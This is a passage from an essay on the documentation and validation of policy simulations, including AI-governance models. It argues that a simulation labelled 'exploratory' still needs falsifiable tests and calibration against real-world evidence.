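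Their case for documentation would hold even if the Act didn't apply. Imperial's COVID-19 model influenced governments around the world before its developers had published its specification, and critics objected that outsiders couldn't judge whether it represented the epidemic properly. Documentation is also necessary after a policy takes effect. If the policy disappoints, the simulation may have been wrong, or the government may have carried out a different policy from the one simulated. An agency with no record of the modellers' assumptions can't tell which.

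### When "only exploratory" becomes an excuse

A modeller who calls a simulation exploratory still has to test it. If no outcome could count against the simulation, its users would have no reason to prefer it to a guess.

Modellers can honestly label a simulation exploratory. Requiring accurate forecasts from every simulation would rule out many that could expose a serious weakness in a plan, and Sargent notes that each increase in confidence in a model costs more than the last. But an exploratory claim can still be wrong. The code may contain an error, the conditions for failure may be impossible, or a plausible assumption that the modeller left out may reverse the result. Modellers can check for all three problems without making forecasts.

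Exploration should also lead to tests outside the simulation. Paz describes policies as hypotheses that governments should test and revise. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends calibrating a simulation against observed behaviour, treating its results as hypotheses, and updating it as evidence from real policies accumulates. If simulated developers split large training runs to avoid a reporting rule, the regulator can look for split runs after the rule takes effect. By recording such results beforehand and keeping those that turn out to be wrong, the regulator would gradually learn how much attention the simulation's warnings deserve.

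A paper misuses the label "exploratory" if it calls a model exploratory in the methods section and then claims in the summary that a policy cuts incidents by 40%. Encouragingly, Wu and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed kept to general patterns, but one claimed to present a realistic stock market without comparing it with a real one.

A funder could require the modellers to test something by a set date, even if the test is small. For the healthcare simulation, the date might be six months after a real organisation starts using the scheme. For the company with the rogue agent, it might be the next drill.

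The company could also test whether the simulation's realism matters. It could give one group of staff the most realistic version and another group a version whose agents act at random, then count the real gaps each group finds. If the second group finds just as many, the company doesn't need to pay for realistic agents, and it shouldn't cite their realism as a reason to trust the results.
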